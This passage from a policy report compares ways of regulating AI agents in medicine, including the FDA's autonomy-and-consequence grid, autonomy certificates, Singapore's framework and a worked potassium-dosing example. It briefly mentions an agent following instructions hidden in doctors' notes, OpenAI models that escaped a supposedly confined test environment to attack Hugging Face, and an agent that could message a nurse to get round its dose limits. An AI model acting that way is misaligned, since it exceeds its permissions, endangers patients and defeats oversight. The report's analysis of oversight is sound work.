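The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. In one of the most detailed letters, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports considering independence and consequences together, but only to decide how a company should manage risks and what evidence it needs. The Chamber does not want a product's place on the grid to determine its legal class or route to market, which statutes already govern.

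The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise place similar devices differently. It warns against abrupt steps, where a slightly different description brings a much heavier burden and makers design around the boundary instead of the risk. The AI Act has such a step between systems that pass the Article 6(3) filter and those that carry the full high-risk duties. But if the scale had no steps, a company could not look up what it must do, and an inspector would find it hard to prove a breach.

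On two points the Chamber disagrees with the direction the FDA seems to be taking:

- *Patients as users.* The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber objects to any such presumption and would consider what safeguards come before the output affects care, including the presence and qualifications of a human reviewer.
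- *Competence.* The Chamber dislikes the word because it suggests general, human-like ability, and would test devices on specific tasks. The FDA already ties its tests to the device's intended use, so much of this dispute is about wording.

The Chamber is right to distinguish a tool whose output a patient will discuss with a doctor next month from one that recommends changing a dose tonight. The Chamber's reliance on reviewers is less convincing, because qualified doctors missed many errors in the trials where AI gave wrong advice. A regulator would need to know how often a reviewer catches such errors.

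The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, a position few commenters would oppose. Its general policy is more specific. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies in June to keep AI under physician oversight. Those policies are hard to reconcile with the fully autonomous end of the FDA's grid. Doctors know a great deal about what can go wrong with a prescription, but they also have a professional interest in continuing to be the ones who approve it.

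Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is compatible with physician oversight only if the law can separate a fault in the product from a fault in the physician's review. That will be difficult when an agent proposes a plausible but wrong dose and a tired doctor approves it.

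Some legal experts doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors while the FDA regulates devices, and an agent that prescribes has features of both a doctor and a device.

Some of these disagreements are older than the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency already had sufficient powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. MedTech Dive found that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new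 requirements. That disagreement will matter more if the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, because somebody will then have to do more monitoring afterwards.

### Other ways to grade an agent

Researchers and governments have proposed several schemes that are not specific to medicine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose five levels run from the user as operator to the user as observer, also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit evidence to an independent body, which would set the highest level at which the agent may run, given its abilities and its surroundings. A significant change to the agent would require a new certificate. Testers could find the right level by measuring how little human involvement the agent needs to reach the required accuracy. If an agent is accurate enough only when a person approves its important steps, it shouldn't run with a person only observing.

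A level of autonomy leaves out the stakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead describe agents with a profile of four properties:

- *autonomy*, or how far the agent acts without people;
- *efficacy*, or how much it can change its environment;
- *goal complexity*, or how difficult and layered its goals can be;
- *generality*, or how wide a range of tasks it can do.

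They compare systems as different as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving cars. Both choose their own moves, but AlphaGo's moves affect only a game, while a car can kill someone. A profile shows this difference, which a single scale of autonomy would hide. But a profile doesn't directly set duties. Five grades on each of four properties would give 625 profiles, and a legislator would still have to decide which combinations matter.

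Nannini and colleagues would have a provider go through its inventory of the agent's external actions and check which laws each one triggers, depending on the field, the type of action and whose rights it affects. The GDPR applies to an accounting agent that processes invoices, because the invoices contain personal data about staff and suppliers. If the agent also assesses people's creditworthiness, it becomes high-risk under the AI Act, and if it gives investment advice, financial-market rules apply too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can apply when a coding agent adds code to products with digital elements.

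This mapping needs no new legislation, and it can reveal duties that a single grade would miss. But it has the same gaps as existing law. For Meta's support assistant, it would have identified data protection duties for password resets, but no rule about how much authority such an assistant should have.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations deploying agents assess the possible impact, based on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They should also assess how likely mistakes are, given the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. They should then limit the agent's tools and permissions and decide which actions need a person's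 approval first, such as payments or other irreversible steps.

| Scheme | What it grades | Who does the grading | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA grid | Activity and the consequence of an error | The maker, with FDA review | Before sale, perhaps with monitoring afterwards |
| Autonomy certificates | The user's involvement | An independent body, using the developer's evidence | Before use and after significant changes |
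| Agent profiles | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Left open | Left open |
| Action-to-law mapping | Each external action | The provider | Before sale, with updates when the actions change |
| Singapore's framework | Impact and likelihood of harm | The organisation that deploys the agent | Before deployment, with monitoring afterwards |

Singapore's framework has an advantage because the deploying organisation knows which accounts the agent can use and who will supervise it. But that organisation also wants to use the agent, and the framework does not require anyone else to check the organisation's assessment. The mapping has a similar weakness, since the provider writes the inventory. Certificates would avoid this conflict of interest but would require an institution that does not yet exist.

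### A potassium result, a dose and an order

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage patients' potassium. Too little or too much can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. One patient's morning result is 3.2 millimoles per litre, just below the usual minimum of about 3.5. The agent reads the result, proposes an extra 20 millimoles as a tablet and sends the order to the ward. The nurse who gives the tablet will mainly check that it matches the order, not whether the order is right.

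The order could be wrong for several reasons. If someone took the blood from an arm with a drip in it, the fluid may have diluted the sample and made the result falsely low. If the patient's kidneys are failing, they may not clear the extra potassium.

The agent belongs at "supervised action" on the FDA's grid if a doctor has to approve each order, and at "fully autonomous" if not. The consequences are severe in both cases because the agent could order a dangerous dose.

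Suppose the hospital removes the approval step but adds limits. The agent may order tablets but never an infusion. It may give one extra dose of 20 millimoles, then must wait for a new blood test. The patient must have had a normal kidney test in the past day, and each order waits an hour so staff can cancel it. Orders outside these limits go to a doctor and so remain supervised. Orders within them are still fully autonomous, but a mistake would usually do much less damage, so they move down the consequences axis. The agent therefore has two places on the grid, which is a good reason to grade each function or action instead of the whole product. The AI Act would probably give every version of the agent the same high-risk class.

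Invented figures can illustrate how the versions might compare. Out of 1,000 proposed orders, 20 are wrong. Fifteen are large errors that break a limit, and five are small errors within the limits. The limits also stop 100 correct orders. A doctor catches 60% of the wrong orders they review.

| Version | Orders a doctor reviews | Large errors that reach patients | Small errors that reach patients |
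|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves every order | 1,000 | 6 | 2 |
| No approval and no limits | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Limits, with other orders referred to a doctor | 115 | 6 | 5 |

The limits give the same protection against large errors as having the doctor approve every action, with about an eighth of the reviewing. If the doctor used some of the time saved to study the referred cases and caught 80% of the errors in them, only three large errors would reach patients. This result depends on the limits referring most large errors to the doctor, which someone would have to test. It suggests that a regulator who considers only whether a person approves each action could prefer the worse arrangement.

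The details of a limit matter. If the hospital capped each order at 20 millimoles but not the total, the agent might treat a slow response from the ordering system as a failed order and resubmit it. Six orders would total 120 millimoles. Reversibility depends on time and staffing. Staff can cancel an order until the nurse gives the tablet, but the hour's delay doesn't help if nobody is checking the screen at four in the morning.

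Limits can also harm patients. Someone with a result of 2.6 may need treatment quickly, and an agent that can only call a doctor will leave that person untreated if the doctor doesn't come. The FDA recognises a similar problem in its questions about tools that decide when to refer a patient, since unnecessary and missed referrals can both do harm.

### Authority and stakes for duties, capability for evidence

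These schemes suggest a combined approach. An agent's permissions and the stakes involved would determine its duties, such as keeping records, reporting incidents, asking for approval or undergoing an independent review. Its capabilities would determine what evidence its maker needs.

Capability affects what kind of evidence is needed because it affects how a system can fail. If the hospital's software used a fixed table with 11 potassium levels and four grades of kidney function, a tester could check all 44 combinations in an afternoon. An agent based on a language model may also read the doctors' notes, and it may misunderstand one or follow an instruction hidden in them. Because no tester can try every possible note, the maker would need varied cases, repeated runs and deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, even if it had the same authority as the table.

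A company can combine the two designs. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational product with a fixed protocol inside it. The language model handles the conversation but isn't allowed to invent a treatment. But MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so observers may disagree about whether a product like UpDoc counts as one that does.

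Authority and stakes would affect how much evidence is enough. By the same 95% limit that applies to capability tests, an agent that makes no serious error in $n$ independent cases could still have a true error rate of up to about

$$e_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a regulator accepts a rate of up to 1% for small errors but only 0.1% for large ones. To qualify, an agent confined to single tablets would need about 300 cases without an error, while one that could order any dose would need 3,000 without a large error. At 40 orders a day in shadow deployment, the first test would take eight days and the second 75. The agent in the table above, with 15 large errors in 1,000 orders, would soon fail the stricter test, but the hospital might still be able to use it within limits.

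By the same arithmetic, if doctors reviewed renewals for 250 patients under Utah's plan and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%. That rate might be acceptable for a cream but not for a blood thinner.

Very strict standards may be impossible to meet in time. Showing that large errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 orders would take 30,000 cases, or about two years at this hospital, and by then the company that supplies the model would probably have replaced it. Pooling data from many hospitals would help. The FDA's idea of a voluntary master file might also help. A model's developer would use the file to confidentially give the agency information such as known weaknesses and health-related test results. Many device makers could then refer to the same file, though each would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

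The combined approach has mixed results on the four cases used earlier to compare use-based and capability-based rules. For Robodebt, the government's power to demand money would have triggered a duty to provide evidence, and comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips would have exposed the fault. Meta would have had to show that its assistant could resist requests for other users' accounts. Few duties would still apply to the dictation program.

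The combined approach fails for the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. It starts with the actions a system is permitted to take, so it would have attached few duties to models with no assigned authority. A regulator could instead grade agents by what they can reach, but the developer believed the test environment confined these models. To address dangers like this, the combined approach would need a separate rule that applies to a model regardless of its permissions.

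### Who checks the permissions?

The limits on the potassium agent are useful only if they work as described. The maker knows the settings it sold the product with, but the hospital controls the accounts and may have connected the agent to other systems. If the agent can also send messages, it could skip the order and ask a nurse to give a dose. An inspector who reads only the maker's documents would miss this.

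Checking a hospital's settings need not be difficult. An auditor could create a fictitious patient with failing kidneys, have the agent's account try to order 60 millimoles, and see whether the ordering system refuses. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could carry out parts of the competence assessment. Those assessors would mostly examine the device before sale, so someone else would have to check the settings at each hospital.

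Permissions will also change. After three months without incident, the ward might ask to raise the limit to 60 millimoles and drop the one-hour delay. The software would be the same, but a mistake could do much more harm. The regulator could include the widest permitted settings in its approval. A hospital could then tighten them freely but would need new evidence to go beyond them.

US device law already has a similar arrangement for manufacturers. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a company describes future changes in advance and can then make them without a new application. The potassium agent's manufacturer might propose raising the limit to 40 millimoles after 3,000 monitored orders without a serious error. But such plans cover only the manufacturer's changes, and a hospital could widen the agent's authority in less visible ways, for instance by letting doctors approve orders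 in batches of 50. Anyone who examined the record of how long each approval took would see this.

This would not work for the bakery owner who lets her email assistant reject job applicants, because she will not file evidence and no authority could inspect millions of personal accounts. The assistant's maker would have to build in the outer limits. It could also report how often users remove the approval steps, without identifying the users, so that a regulator could see whether those steps still act as a check in practice.

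### A comparison with cars

SAE International, an engineering association, defines a scale of driving automation, from level 0 to level 5, that has been widely used for years. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 it drives itself under stated conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4 it must be able to reach a safe stop without the driver's help, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

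The scale's most useful idea for agents is probably its stated operating conditions, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. In 2023, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a level 3 system that worked only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. "Level 3" means little without those conditions, and "autonomous" likewise describes the potassium agent poorly without the dose, the kidney test and the time until the next blood sample.

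Cars also show that naming a supervisor does not ensure supervision. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver is formally in charge throughout. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator found that the system's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla added more warnings through a software update. Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. A health regulator would likewise have to check whether a system that needs a doctor to approve its orders is designed to keep the doctor's attention on the task.

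The comparison is weaker when something goes wrong. A level 4 car that can't continue can usually stop at the side of the road. If the potassium agent stops, the patient still has low potassium. For the agent to stop safely, a doctor has to answer the call, and the hospital would have to show that one is available at night.
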